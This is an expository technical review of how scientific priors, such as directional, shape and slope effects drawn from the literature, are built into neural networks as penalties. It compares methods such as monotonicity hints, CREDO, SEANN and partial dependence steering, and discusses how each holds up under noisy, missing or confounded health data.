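# Building scientific knowledge into neural networks as constraints on learned effects, and whether it protects against noisy, missing or wrong information

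## Learned effects, prior knowledge and imperfect data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs match recorded examples. Given a person's age, weight and blood pressure, a network can output an estimated risk of heart disease. Scientists often know something about such a relation before they collect any data, for example that more of a toxin does no good, or roughly how much harm each extra dose does. Several research communities build this knowledge into the network, under names such as informed, physics-informed or shape-constrained machine learning. They want a model whose behaviour agrees with established science, and many of them also expect it to stay accurate when the data are poor. The idea suits health research, where data can be scarce, noisy and ethically sensitive, as Guimbaud, Plantevit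 and colleagues (2025) point out in *SEANN*. Their method, also called SEANN, trains a network to stay consistent with effect sizes from the published literature.

### Fitting a network and reading off its effects

Training starts from $N$ examples, each of which pairs a list of inputs $x$ with a recorded outcome $y$. A network $f$ with parameters $\theta$ turns the inputs into a prediction $f_\theta(x)$, and a formula called the loss condenses all the errors into one number. For numerical outcomes the usual loss is the mean squared error:

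$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f_\theta(x^{(i)})-y^{(i)}\bigr)^2$$

An algorithm called gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Researchers then measure accuracy on a test set, which they did not use for training.

The loss has no term for the effect of any single input, so two networks with the same loss can respond quite differently when one input changes and the others stay fixed. The resulting change in a network's prediction is its learned effect of that input. For an input $x_j$ and a step $h$, it is $f(x_j+h,\ \text{rest})-f(x_j,\ \text{rest})$.

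This difference is the same for everybody in a linear formula, but it can vary from person to person in a neural network, so researchers need a summary. A common one is partial dependence, which Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026) use as the target of their training method in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*. To compute it for age, one sets everybody's age to 50, leaves their other inputs unchanged and averages the predictions, then does the same for 51, and so on. Because the resulting curve is an average, it can rise even if the prediction falls for some individuals. Researchers can also use Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the inputs, and plot an input's share against its value to see its effect.

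Anyone with the network can compute a learned effect exactly, but observational data alone do not determine the true effect in the world. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a network that predicts body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) from miles run per week, calories eaten and other habits. If the training data contain only fit, active runners with large appetites, the network may learn that eating more goes with a lower BMI. That correlation holds among those runners but fails for heavy eaters who do not run.

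Their example also shows two meanings of "effect". Owning a dog may lead a person to walk more, and walking lowers BMI. The dog's direct effect on BMI is zero, because owning one makes no difference when miles walked are held fixed. Its total effect includes the effect of the extra walking, so it is not zero. The learned effect defined above holds every other input fixed, so it is a direct effect whenever the intermediate variable is among the inputs. Anyone who imposes a number from a published study on a network therefore has to check which of the two effects the study measured.

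### Direction, shape and slope

Here, a prior is information about an effect that comes from outside the training data. Priors differ in how tightly they constrain the effect.

The weakest common form of prior knowledge is a directional, or monotone, prior, which fixes only the direction of an effect. For example, a higher exam score never lowers an applicant's chance of admission to a university. Formally, whenever $t\le t'$, the prediction at $t$ is no higher than the prediction at $t'$, whatever the other inputs are. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, uses priors of this sort for wildfires, whose severity should not fall as temperature rises. A network that ignores temperature also satisfies this prior, because the prior allows predicted severity to stay constant.

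A shape prior specifies the form of a curve and leaves its numbers to be estimated from the data. For example, the risk of death is raised for very thin people, lowest somewhere in the middle and higher again for heavy people, so plotting it against body weight gives a J-shaped curve. Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues (2026) used this curve and several others from the health literature in a large simulation study, *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling*. One of the others stays flat up to a threshold and then climbs, as deaths may do with air pollution. Another climbs and then levels off, as a drug's side effects do at high doses. A directional prior would be correct for these two curves but not for the J-shaped one.

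The slope prior is the strongest kind, under which each unit of an input changes the outcome by a stated amount, as when a taxi fare rises by two euros per kilometre. In medicine, these amounts come mostly from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into a pooled effect size. Guimbaud and colleagues use these pooled effects as the priors for their network. Because a slope prior fixes the direction and size of an effect and requires it to be linear, it can help the most when it is right, but it can also be wrong in the most ways. For example, the air pollution curve with a threshold satisfies a directional prior but violates every possible slope prior.

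There are two ways to impose prior knowledge on a network, as a soft constraint or a hard one. Bizzarri, Fraccaroli and colleagues (2024), in *Integration between constrained optimization and deep networks*, define a soft constraint as one that a model may violate with a penalty, and a hard constraint as one that every admissible model must satisfy. In practice, a soft constraint is an extra term in the loss that grows as the learned effect departs from the prior, with a weight that sets the strength of the penalty. Enough contrary data can override it. A hard constraint is usually built into the network's structure, so that no amount of data can make the learned effect contradict the prior. Bizzarri and colleagues say that hard constraints make training harder but give "more robust and accurate predictions". Whether they do depends a good deal on what "robust" refers to.

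### The ways data can be imperfect

In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 studies and found eight concepts of robustness, including robustness to altered inputs, missing data, wrong labels and a change of population. Seven imperfections matter most for networks with built-in knowledge.

Outcome noise is random error in the recorded outcome. The standard model is $y=f(x)+\varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ is equally likely to raise or lower the recorded value. In medicine, outcome noise can arise when experts disagree about a diagnosis.

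Measurement error is error in the recorded inputs. In its simplest form, which statisticians call classical error, the recorded value is the true value plus an independent random error, as with repeated readings from one bathroom scale. Other errors tend to go in one direction. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, mention self-reported weight, which people tend to understate, especially heavier people. Differential error depends on the outcome, as when patients search their memories harder than healthy people do. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* calls measurement error a concern in nearly all environmental and occupational epidemiology. Thiébaut and colleagues note that classical error in a single input tends to make a curved relation look straighter than it is, which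 can hide a real threshold.

Error in the inputs when a model is in use is a separate problem from error during training. For example, a busy clinic may not follow a research team's protocol of averaging several blood pressure readings taken under standard conditions. Luijken and colleagues simulated this mismatch with a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, using one input. They tracked the c-statistic, which is 0.5 when a model ranks patients no better than chance and 1 when the ranking is perfect, and the calibration slope, which is 1 when the spread of predicted risks is right. With purely random error of equal size in development and in use, the c-statistic was 0.70 in both places and the slope was 1. When the inputs were noisier in use, the c-statistic fell from 0.75 to 0.66 and the slope fell to 0.38, so the predicted risks were far too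 extreme. When the inputs were cleaner in use, the c-statistic rose from 0.66 to 0.75, but the slope rose to about 3.1 because the model had been fitted to noisy inputs and its predictions stayed much too close to the average.

A model fitted to noisy inputs is therefore suited to predicting from noisy inputs. A clean test uses inputs without error, while a noisy test uses inputs with the same kind of error as the training data. The two tests measure performance under different conditions and can rank two models in opposite orders.

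Missing values do the least harm when data are missing completely at random, meaning that the gaps are unrelated to any variable, as when a laboratory drops a few test tubes. They are more likely to mislead when, for example, the sickest patients skip the questionnaire. Many networks cannot accept empty cells, so analysts fill them in. The crudest method, mean imputation, replaces each missing value with the average of the recorded ones, so everyone who left a question on diet blank is given the average answer.

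Sometimes the data lack a whole variable. If that variable influences both an input and the outcome, it is a confounder, and omitting it distorts the learned effect of that input. Suppose the BMI data had no column for exercise. Runners eat more and weigh less, so the learned effect of calories would include part of the effect of running.

The last two imperfections are small samples and use outside the training range. With few samples, very different functions fit the data about equally well, and which one the network learns depends on chance. Claes and colleagues test their method with as few as 50 training examples. Use outside the training range is harder still, because the data don't constrain the network there. To simulate this, the same team discarded every training example in which one input exceeded 0.75, then tested on the full range from 0 to 1.

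A claim of robustness means something different in each of these cases, and so does the value of collecting more data.

| Imperfection | What a robust model would have to do | Would more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome noise | Find the underlying relation despite scattered outcomes | Yes, random errors average out |
| Measurement error in training inputs | Predict well from equally noisy inputs, or else recover the effect of the true input | With the prediction, yes; with the effect, no |
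| Error in inputs at use | Stay accurate and calibrated when precision changes | No, the training data do not contain the change |
| Missing values | Predict for incomplete records without distorted effects | Only in part, since crude filling-in distorts relations at any sample size |
| Missing confounder | Credit an input with its own effect only | No |
| Few samples | Match a model trained on many | Yes |
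| Use outside the training range | Stay right where there were no examples | No, unless the new data extend the range |

A prior adds information from outside the data, so it seems most likely to help in the rows where more data of the same kind do not. In several of those rows, though, the concern is whether the learned effect is correct, which ordinary accuracy scores do not measure.

### Accuracy and correctness

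A study of prostate cancer shows that two models can be equally accurate even when one has learned implausible effects. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, predicted ten-year survival from the records of 85,432 patients. After surveying five clinicians, they chose nine inputs, such as age and tumour stage, for which higher values should always mean lower survival. They then trained two models with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and imposed the nine directions on one of them. Both models had an area under the curve (c-statistic) of 0.77. In the unconstrained model, predicted survival went up and down as the stage advanced, even though it had trained on more than 68,000 patients, and some of the reversals occurred in regions with plenty of data. A neural network trained on the same task had the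 same fault. The constraints improved accuracy only in the smallest training sets, of 100 and 200 patients.

Kriuk found a similar split in 26,681 wildfire records, again with tree-based models. When he raised and lowered a weather input slightly, the unconstrained model's prediction moved in the opposite direction to the textbook one in nearly half of the cases where it moved noticeably. Forcing the model to follow the textbook direction made its predictions slightly worse, by about 0.05 on an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1. Kriuk proves that the violation rate and the loss of accuracy are logically independent, so a model can violate a prior almost everywhere even when enforcing it would not reduce accuracy. The violation rate does not show whether the model or the textbook is wrong about these fires.

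A learned effect can look wrong and still fit the data correctly. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) describes a model, trained on 14,199 pneumonia patients, in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. The pattern was real, because the hospitals had treated asthmatics aggressively and the treatment worked. The model was fine for predicting outcomes in patients who would get the same care, but using it to decide who needed a hospital bed would have given asthmatics low priority.

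Three claims about a network with a built-in prior therefore need separate evidence: that it predicts better on clean data, that it predicts better on data as flawed as its training data, and that it has learned the right effect.

### Mercury and fish

A small artificial example from Guimbaud and colleagues is useful for keeping these claims apart, since in artificial data the true effects are known. The outcome is a health risk. Mercury raises it by 1 per unit, and fish intake lowers it by 2 per unit:

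$$\text{risk}=\text{constant}+1\cdot\text{mercury}-2\cdot\text{fish}$$

Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, so a unit is one standard deviation. Their correlation is 0.8, so people who eat a lot of fish tend to carry a lot of mercury. The full version adds two more inputs, perceived stress and BMI, which also affect the risk but are unrelated to the first two. The data consist of 1,000 artificial people, 600 of whom are used for training.

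The coefficients 1 and −2 are direct effects, each with the other input held fixed. Fish is also a source of mercury, so a study of people who eat more fish would measure a total effect, which is a different number. Fish intake also confounds the effect of mercury, because it increases mercury exposure and affects the risk directly.

*Separation of Risks and Benefits of Seafood Intake* (Budtz-Jørgensen, Grandjean and Weihe, 2006) analysed a cohort of 1,022 births in the Faroe Islands, whose children took neurological tests at ages 7 and 14. The estimated harm from mercury grew when the analysis adjusted for the mothers' fish dinners. The number of dinners only roughly measured the nutrients that reached the child, and after allowing for realistic levels of this imprecision, the estimated harm to motor function was about double the unadjusted figure. *An Approach for Quantitatively Balancing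 Methylmercury Risk and Omega-3 Benefit* calls this pattern, in which studies of fish eaters understate both the harm and the benefit, negative confounding. The artificial example is more severe than the Faroese data in one respect, because most of the mercury in the Faroese data came from whale meat and the correlation between fish dinners and mercury in cord blood was only about 0.25.

Guimbaud and colleagues damage their artificial data in several ways. They add random error to the inputs, delete the fish column and, in a version with a yes-or-no outcome, remove values completely at random and fill the gaps with the mean. Each time, they score the predictions and the learned effects separately, judging the effects by comparing the network's Shapley values with those of the true formula.

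## Penalties that pull a network toward a known effect

Written as a formula, a soft constraint adds a prior loss to the prediction loss:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{pred}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{prior}}(\theta)$$

Gradient descent lowers the sum, and the rest of training can stay the same. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much prediction error may increase to bring the network closer to the prior. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives the unconstrained network.

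One case is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose the network has a single input with variance 1, and its predictions lie on a straight line of slope $b$. The data alone would give a slope of $b_{\text{data}}$, the published slope is $v$, and the prior loss is the squared difference between $b$ and $v$. Apart from a constant, the total loss is

$$(b-b_{\text{data}})^2+\lambda(b-v)^2,\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad b=\frac{b_{\text{data}}+\lambda v}{1+\lambda}$$

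The learned slope is a weighted average of the slope in the data and the slope in the literature. If these are 0.4 and 1, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 1, the network learns a slope of 0.7.

The number of examples does not appear in this formula because both losses are averages. Ten times as much data would give a more precise estimate of $b_{\text{data}}$ but would not weaken the pull of the prior. Researchers who want the prior to have less influence as data accumulate have to lower $\lambda$ or sum the prediction errors instead of averaging them.

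### Penalising changes in the wrong direction

For a directional prior, the penalty only has to detect changes that go the wrong way. In 1996, Sill and Abu-Mostafa, in *Monotonicity Hints*, did this by comparing pairs of inputs. They took a list of inputs $x$ and made a copy $x'$ in which one input had moved by a random amount, in the direction that should raise the outcome. The prediction for the copy should then be at least as high as the original prediction, so the penalty for the pair is

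$$E=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } f(x')\ge f(x)\\[2pt] \bigl(f(x)-f(x')\bigr)^2 & \text{if } f(x')<f(x)\end{cases}$$

The prior loss is the average of $E$ over many pairs. Since $E$ does not involve a recorded outcome, researchers can generate as many pairs as they like. Sill and Abu-Mostafa generated 500 for each input.

They derived the penalty from Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining a prior belief with evidence. They assumed that, before any data are seen, the probability that a function is the best one falls exponentially as its average violation grows. Taking logarithms turns that assumption into a penalty proportional to the violation, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly one believes in the direction. In this derivation the fit to the data is a sum over the examples, so a larger dataset gradually outweighs the belief.

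Sill and Abu-Mostafa tested the method on two tasks: predicting which credit card applicants would default, and predicting from five blood tests how much a patient drank. Over 200 random splits of the data, the credit error was 21.8% with the penalty, 24.6% for the plain network and 23.4% for a network whose training stopped early to avoid overfitting. On the drinking task, the mean squared errors were 0.830, 0.920 and 0.871, respectively. The only knowledge from outside the data was the belief that each effect had a single direction. They did not know the directions in advance, so they fitted a linear model to the training data and copied the signs of its weights.

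In 2018, Muralidhar, Islam and colleagues, in *Incorporating Prior Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the domain adapted neural network, or DANN, which penalises the size of a wrong-way change without squaring it. For pairs of cases in which the input should push the outcome up, their prior loss is

$$L_{\text{prior}}=\sum_{i}\mathbf 1\bigl[x_{i1}<x_{i2}\ \text{and}\ f(x_{i1})>f(x_{i2})\bigr]\cdot\max\bigl(0,\ f(x_{i1})-f(x_{i2})\bigr)$$

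The bracket equals 1 when the pair breaks the rule and 0 otherwise.

An unsquared penalty can remove a violation that a squared penalty would only shrink. Suppose the data favour a drop of 0.1 where the prior forbids any drop, and the prediction loss is the squared distance from that drop. A squared penalty with a weight of 1 leaves a drop of 0.05, and a weight of 9 still leaves 0.01, because the penalty's slope approaches zero as the violation shrinks. An unsquared penalty has a constant slope, so a weight of 0.2 removes the drop completely. The hints network on the credit task still had some violations, which averaged 0.00002 on new pairs, down from 0.005 without the penalty.

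DANN also differs in where its pairs come from. One of its tasks was to predict how much oxygen dissolves in seawater. For each measurement of temperature, salinity and pressure, Muralidhar and colleagues used a known formula to calculate the oxygen level at that pressure and at pressures 5 and 10 decibars higher. Each pair therefore consisted of two training examples with known outcomes, whose inputs differed only in pressure. Medical records rarely contain two people who are identical except for their mercury level, so a researcher using them would have to make altered copies without outcomes, as Sill and Abu-Mostafa did.

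The same paper has a penalty for predictions outside a normal range. This penalty is a prior about the outcome rather than about an effect, and the range can be too narrow. Muralidhar and colleagues set it to one standard deviation on either side of the mean, which would exclude about a third of the correct values if the outcome were normally distributed.

Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, object that pairwise penalties have no reference for what correct behaviour looks like. Their method measures violations against a straight line, in four steps:

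1. Take a batch of training cases and fit a line to the network's own predictions as a function of input $j$. Its slope is $a_j=\text{Cov}(x_j,f)/\text{Var}(x_j)$.
2. Sort the cases from the lowest prediction to the highest.
3. For each pair of neighbours in this order, calculate the change in the prediction, $\Delta f$, and the change along the line, $a_j\,\Delta x_j$.
4. Wherever the prediction rises by less than the line, square the shortfall $\max(0,\ a_j\Delta x_j-\Delta f)$. Add up the squares and divide by the number of cases.

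This penalty measures straightness more than direction, as an example with three cases and input values of 0, 1 and 2 shows. Predictions of 0, 1 and 4 rise throughout, as the prior requires, but the fitted slope is 2, so the first step falls short by 1 and the penalty is 1/3. Predictions of 4, 2 and 0 fall throughout, with a fitted slope of −2. Sorting puts these cases in reverse order, every step matches the line exactly, and the penalty is zero. Salim and colleagues expect the fitted slope to be positive for a rising effect, but nothing in the formula makes it positive, so the direction has to come from the data. They acknowledge that a straight reference line can bias curved effects, and that comparing only neighbours within a batch can miss larger dips.

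Another difficulty is that neighbours in the sorted list are different people, who differ in all their inputs. Suppose a network has learned the true effects in the mercury and fish example, 1 for mercury and −2 for fish, and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.8. A line fitted to its predictions against mercury alone has a slope of $1-2\times0.8=-0.6$, because people with more mercury also eat more fish. DIM would therefore compare a correct network with a falling line, even though the network's learned effect for mercury is positive.

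### Matching the slope of a stated curve

When scientists know the shape of an effect as well as its direction, they can penalise departures from the slope of the known curve. The method of Kancheti and colleagues, which they call CREDO, does this with the network's gradient, meaning the rate at which its prediction changes as one input changes very slightly. For a numerical outcome the prior loss is

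$$L_{\text{prior}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{j}\Bigl|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x^{(i)}\bigr)-g_j'\bigl(x_j^{(i)}\bigr)\Bigr|-\epsilon\Bigr)$$

Here $g_j$ is the stated curve for input $j$ and $g_j'$ is its slope. The inner sum covers only the inputs that have a prior, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. Suppose the prior is that each weekly mile of running lowers BMI by 0.1, and the tolerance is 0.01. If the network's gradient for one person is −0.04, the mismatch is 0.06 and the penalty for that person is 0.05.

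Kancheti and colleagues match slopes rather than heights because experts often know how an outcome changes without knowing its level. Curves that differ only by a constant have the same slope, so nobody has to specify the constant or choose a baseline value of the input. For an input believed to have no effect, the prior slope is zero everywhere, as it is for race in their model that predicts whether people will reoffend.

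An expert who knows only the shape of an effect cannot supply $g_j$. In that case, Kancheti and colleagues choose a formula with the right shape, such as $at^2$ for a U-shaped drug effect, and use the value of $a$ that gives the best accuracy on validation data. For a shape as loose as "rising", they use the simplest formula that fits the description. This makes the prior stronger than what the expert said. If the simplest formula is a straight line, for example, the prior specifies a constant slope, although the expert gave only a direction.

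CREDO comes in separate versions for different kinds of effect. The formula above is for a direct effect, since the gradient with respect to one input holds the others fixed. For a total effect, the method replaces the gradient by the total derivative, which also follows the change through the intermediate variables $z_k$:

$$\frac{df}{dt}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial t}+\sum_k\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k}\cdot\frac{dz_k}{dt}$$

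In the dog example, suppose that each dog adds 5 miles of walking a week and each mile lowers BMI by 0.1. The direct term is zero, the term through walking is $-0.1\times5$, and the total effect is −0.5 per dog. Calculating the total effect requires knowing which variables lie between the input and the outcome and how strongly each responds, and there must be no unmeasured confounders between the input and those variables. The data cannot determine the causal diagram, because several diagrams can fit them equally well. Without a diagram, only the direct version is available.

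Another version of the penalty uses the natural direct effect, in which the intermediate variables keep the values they would have had at a baseline level of the input. Kancheti and colleagues explain the difference with a trial of a drug that lowers BMI and also changes how much people exercise. If every participant gets a free gym membership, the trial measures the drug's direct effect at one fixed level of exercise. If only people who already exercise get one, the trial measures the direct effect at each person's usual level. If the researchers leave exercise alone, the trial measures the total effect. The three trials can give different results for the same drug, and each result belongs in a different version of the penalty.

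### Using effect sizes from the literature

Medical journals seldom publish curves, but they often publish effect sizes, which SEANN, the method of Guimbaud and colleagues, uses directly. For each person in a batch of training data, SEANN makes a copy with one input shifted by an amount $h$, compares the two predictions, and penalises any mismatch with what the published effect implies. Each of the three common kinds of effect size has its own penalty. In the formulas below, $x\pm h$ means that only the input concerned has shifted, and $p$ is a predicted probability.

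| Published effect | Meaning of $v$ | Penalty for one person |
|---|---|---|
| Regression coefficient | The coefficient | $\bigl(f(x+h)-vh-f(x)\bigr)^2$ |
| Odds ratio | Logarithm of the odds ratio | $\left(\dfrac{e^{vh}\,p(x-h)}{e^{vh}\,p(x-h)-p(x-h)+1}-p(x)\right)^2$ |
| Risk ratio | Logarithm of the risk ratio | $\bigl(e^{-vh}f(x+h)-f(x)\bigr)^2$ |

The penalty is easiest to follow for a regression coefficient, such as mercury's coefficient of 1. Guimbaud and colleagues use $h=1$ for coefficients, so the copy of a person has one more unit of mercury. If the network predicts a risk score of 3.0 for the person and 3.6 for the copy, the penalty is $(3.6-1-3.0)^2=0.16$.

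Odds ratios take one more step. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and an odds ratio is the factor by which the odds grow for each unit of the input. Suppose a meta-analysis reports an odds ratio of 1.5 per unit, and take $h=1$ for simplicity. The copy has one unit less than the real person, and the network predicts a risk of 0.20 for it. That is odds of $0.20/0.80=0.25$. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.375 for the real person, which is a risk of $0.375/1.375\approx0.273$. If the network predicts 0.24 for the real person instead, the penalty is

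$$(0.273-0.24)^2\approx0.0011$$

The network's odds ratio in this example is about 1.26, so the effect it learned has the right direction but is too weak. A directional penalty would be zero here. SEANN also penalises effects that are too strong. For a prediction of 0.30, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.71, the penalty would be about 0.0007.

A risk ratio of 1.5 would raise the same risk of 0.20 to 0.30, so confusing the two kinds of ratio would impose a substantially larger effect. Guimbaud and colleagues derive the risk-ratio penalty from a model for counts, which have no upper limit. When the penalty is applied to probabilities, its target can exceed 1. For example, a risk ratio of 1.5 would raise a risk of 0.80 to 1.20.

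The published effect also has to be converted to the network's units. Networks usually train on standardised inputs, in which one unit is one standard deviation, while a published odds ratio may be per microgram or per ten years. If one standard deviation equals two of the published units, an odds ratio of 1.5 becomes $1.5^2=2.25$ per standard deviation.

Guimbaud and colleagues point out that $h$ can in theory be any number except zero, because a published effect size is the same at every value of the input. In practice, the choice of $h$ changes the strength of the penalty. For a network whose predictions form a straight line of slope $b$, the coefficient penalty equals $h^2(b-v)^2$, so doubling $h$ has the same effect as quadrupling the weight. The penalty also doesn't constrain the curve between the two ends of the step. A straight line of slope $v$ with a regular wave added to it has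 zero penalty if the wave repeats once per step, although such waves usually fit the data poorly.

For odds ratios, Guimbaud and colleagues set $h=1/v$, which keeps the exponential terms small. The step should then always multiply the odds by $e\approx2.72$, so a weaker effect needs a longer step. The step is about 2.5 units for an odds ratio of 1.5 and about 10.5 for an odds ratio of 1.1. If the inputs are standardised, a step of 10.5 moves every copy more than ten standard deviations from the real person, so the penalty compares predictions for real people with predictions for people who could not exist. Guimbaud and colleagues warn that even with this choice of step, the odds-ratio penalty can make training numerically unstable.

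CREDO and SEANN are closely related when the prior is a slope. Dividing SEANN's difference by $h$ and making $h$ very small gives the gradient that CREDO uses. SEANN needs only an extra prediction for each constrained input, while CREDO needs the gradient during training, and gradient descent then differentiates it again. But CREDO can follow a curve whose slope changes from point to point.

### Constraining only the average response

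Partial dependence steering, the method of Claes and colleagues, applies the prior to the average prediction instead of to individual predictions. With $PD(t)$ for the partial dependence at the value $t$, the loss is

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\cdot\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(PD(t_m)-g_\phi(t_m)\bigr)^2$$

where $g_\phi$ is the known shape, $\phi$ stands for its adjustable numbers, and $t_1,\dots,t_M$ are the values at which the method compares the two curves.

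If the numbers in $\phi$ are unknown, the method learns them along with the network. In one application, the strength of concrete grows roughly with the logarithm of its age, so the curve is $\phi_0\ln(\text{age})+\phi_1$, with $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ learned from the data. Training begins by fitting this curve to the recorded strengths. The network then trains for 50 passes through the data, with a penalty for departing from the curve. Next, the method adjusts the curve toward the network's current partial dependence, and the two steps alternate until training ends. These adjustments can change the curve's height and steepness, but the penalty still pulls the network toward a logarithm.

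The starting curve ignores the other inputs, which is a weakness when inputs are correlated. In the mercury and fish example, a line fitted to risk against mercury alone would have a slope of about −0.6 instead of 1, and later adjustments would have to correct it. Claes and colleagues acknowledge that fitting the raw outcomes may not always be the best way to start, and that a poor approximation would probably hurt the model.

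Averages also take a lot of computation. With 300 training examples and a comparison at each one, every comparison averages over all 300, so a full evaluation of the penalty takes 90,000 predictions. Averaging over a random subset of the examples takes less computation and, according to Claes and colleagues, is still unbiased, but it makes the estimated curve less precise.

The average effect can match the prior even when every individual effect is wrong. Suppose the prior is a slope of 1, and the network has learned a slope of 3 for half the people and −1 for the other half. The average slope is 1, so partial dependence steering gives no penalty. SEANN, with a step of 1, gives every person a penalty of 4, since $(3-1)^2=(-1-1)^2=4$. Claes and colleagues mention this cancellation and suggest applying their method to individual curves in future.

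Constraining the effect for every person is not automatically better, though, because a pooled effect size is an average. If the true effect is 3 in one group and −1 in another, SEANN's penalty pulls both groups toward 1 and erases the difference, while partial dependence steering allows it. Penalizing each person's effect therefore also assumes that the effect is the same for everybody, which a meta-analysis does not normally establish.

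Even when an effect is constant, the odds ratio for a whole population can differ from the one that applies to each person in it. Suppose half of a population has a risk of 0.1, the other half has a risk of 0.9, and one unit of exposure multiplies everyone's odds by 1.5. The risks rise to 0.143 and 0.931, so the average risk rises from 0.500 to 0.537. A study that compared only the averages would report an odds ratio of about 1.16. SEANN applies its odds ratio to each person with the other inputs held fixed, so it needs an odds ratio from studies that adjusted for similar variables.

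There is a middle course between exact agreement for each person and agreement on average. In 2021, Wakasugi, in *Sensitivity Direction Learning with Neural Networks*, proposed drawing each person's own response curve, which shows how the prediction for that person changes as one input runs through a set of chosen values. His method fits a straight line to each curve and penalises its slope $a_i$ only when it leaves a stated range:

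$$L_{\text{prior}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\max(0,\ a_i-a_{\max})^2+\max(0,\ a_{\min}-a_i)^2\Bigr]$$

Effects can then differ between people within the limits, and a curve can dip locally as long as its overall slope is acceptable. The confidence interval of a pooled effect size would be a natural choice for the range. SEANN uses only the central estimate, so it penalises a network with an odds ratio of 1.4 even when the meta-analysis gives an interval from 1.3 to 1.7.

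### Where the penalty applies

A penalty can influence the network only near the points at which the method calculates it, and the methods choose these points differently.

| Method | Points at which it checks the effect | What has to agree with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity hints | Random points resembling the training inputs | Each pair of points |
| DANN | Training examples that differ in the constrained input | Each pair of examples |
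| DIM | Neighbouring predictions within a batch | The trend across different cases |
| CREDO | Training points | Each case |
| SEANN | Training points and their shifted copies | Each case |
| Sensitivity direction learning | Chosen values across the input's range | Each case's overall slope |
| Partial dependence steering | Training values, or an evenly spaced grid | The average over all cases |

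Claes and colleagues compare the last two options. When they discard the training examples above 0.75, a penalty at the training values has no points in the upper quarter of the range, so it doesn't constrain the network there. A grid from 0 to 1 covers the gap because the penalty doesn't need recorded outcomes. The method can set everybody's input to 0.9 and compare the average prediction with the known curve, even though nobody in the data has a value of 0.9.

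The choice of where to apply the penalty also matters inside the range of the data. A penalty at the training values concentrates where examples are plentiful and the network needs the least help. An evenly spaced grid gives rare values the same importance as common ones, but the known curve then has to be right over the whole grid. A logarithm that describes the first weeks of a process may not describe its later years, and where there are no data, the prediction loss will not pull the network away from a mistaken curve.

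Correlated inputs also create gaps in the data, because a combination of values can be rare even when each value is common. In the mercury and fish data, mercury has a standard deviation of 1 overall, but only 0.6 among people with the same fish intake. SEANN's one-unit step holds fish intake fixed, so it moves a person by 1.7 of those smaller standard deviations, to a combination that is rare in the data. The data are least informative about this kind of change, so the prior can add the most there, but there are also few observations to check it against.

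### Choosing the weight

Many researchers have set the weight by trial. Sill and Abu-Mostafa used 5,000, which they describe as somewhat arbitrary and simply high enough to discourage violations. Muralidhar and colleagues tried five values from 0.01 to 3 and kept 1.0, which had the lowest error on the test set. Choosing the weight on separate data would have been stricter, because a test set used to choose a model no longer gives an independent measure of its accuracy. Kancheti and colleagues used weights from 1 to 5 in their main experiments. These weights are not comparable across methods, because they multiply quantities of different sizes: a squared difference in predictions, an absolute difference in gradients and a sum over pairs.

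A more systematic approach is to train with several penalty weights and choose between them on validation data. Claes and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and kept the weight with the lowest prediction error. Salim and colleagues tried six values from 0 to 1 and looked for one that gave a low error without losing much agreement with the expected trend. Wakasugi compared weights by the remaining violations, which decreased up to a weight of 1 and were no lower at 10.

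Choosing the penalty weight by validation error is sensible for prediction on similar data, but it can reject a correct prior when the goal is to learn the right effect. Suppose the fish column is missing from the mercury data. The slope that best predicts risk from mercury alone is −0.6, because mercury also stands in for fish, while the true direct effect is 1. Any weight above zero pulls the slope toward 1 and makes predictions worse. The validation data lack the fish column too, so choosing the weight by validation error would set it to zero even though the prior is correct.

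Guimbaud and colleagues allow for tuning the weights in this way, but they recommend a different rule when plausible effects matter at least as much as accuracy. Each source of information gets a confidence score $c$. For a meta-analysis, the score is its number of participants. For the training data, it is the number of rows times the number of inputs. With $q$ published effects, the weights are

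$$\lambda_i=\frac{\ln c_i}{\sum_{j=0}^{q}\ln c_j}$$

where $i=0$ stands for the training data. The mercury example has 600 training rows and 4 inputs, so $c_0=2{,}400$ and $\ln c_0\approx7.78$. A meta-analysis of 50,000 people has $\ln c_1\approx10.82$. The weights are therefore $7.78/18.60\approx0.42$ for the data and 0.58 for the published effect.

The logarithm makes the rule very insensitive to sample size. If the meta-analysis had 500,000 participants, its weight would rise only to about 0.63. Without the logarithm, the weight of the data would be below 0.05 with the smaller meta-analysis and below 0.005 with the larger one. Guimbaud and colleagues chose the logarithm so that sources with small scores would still have a noticeable influence.

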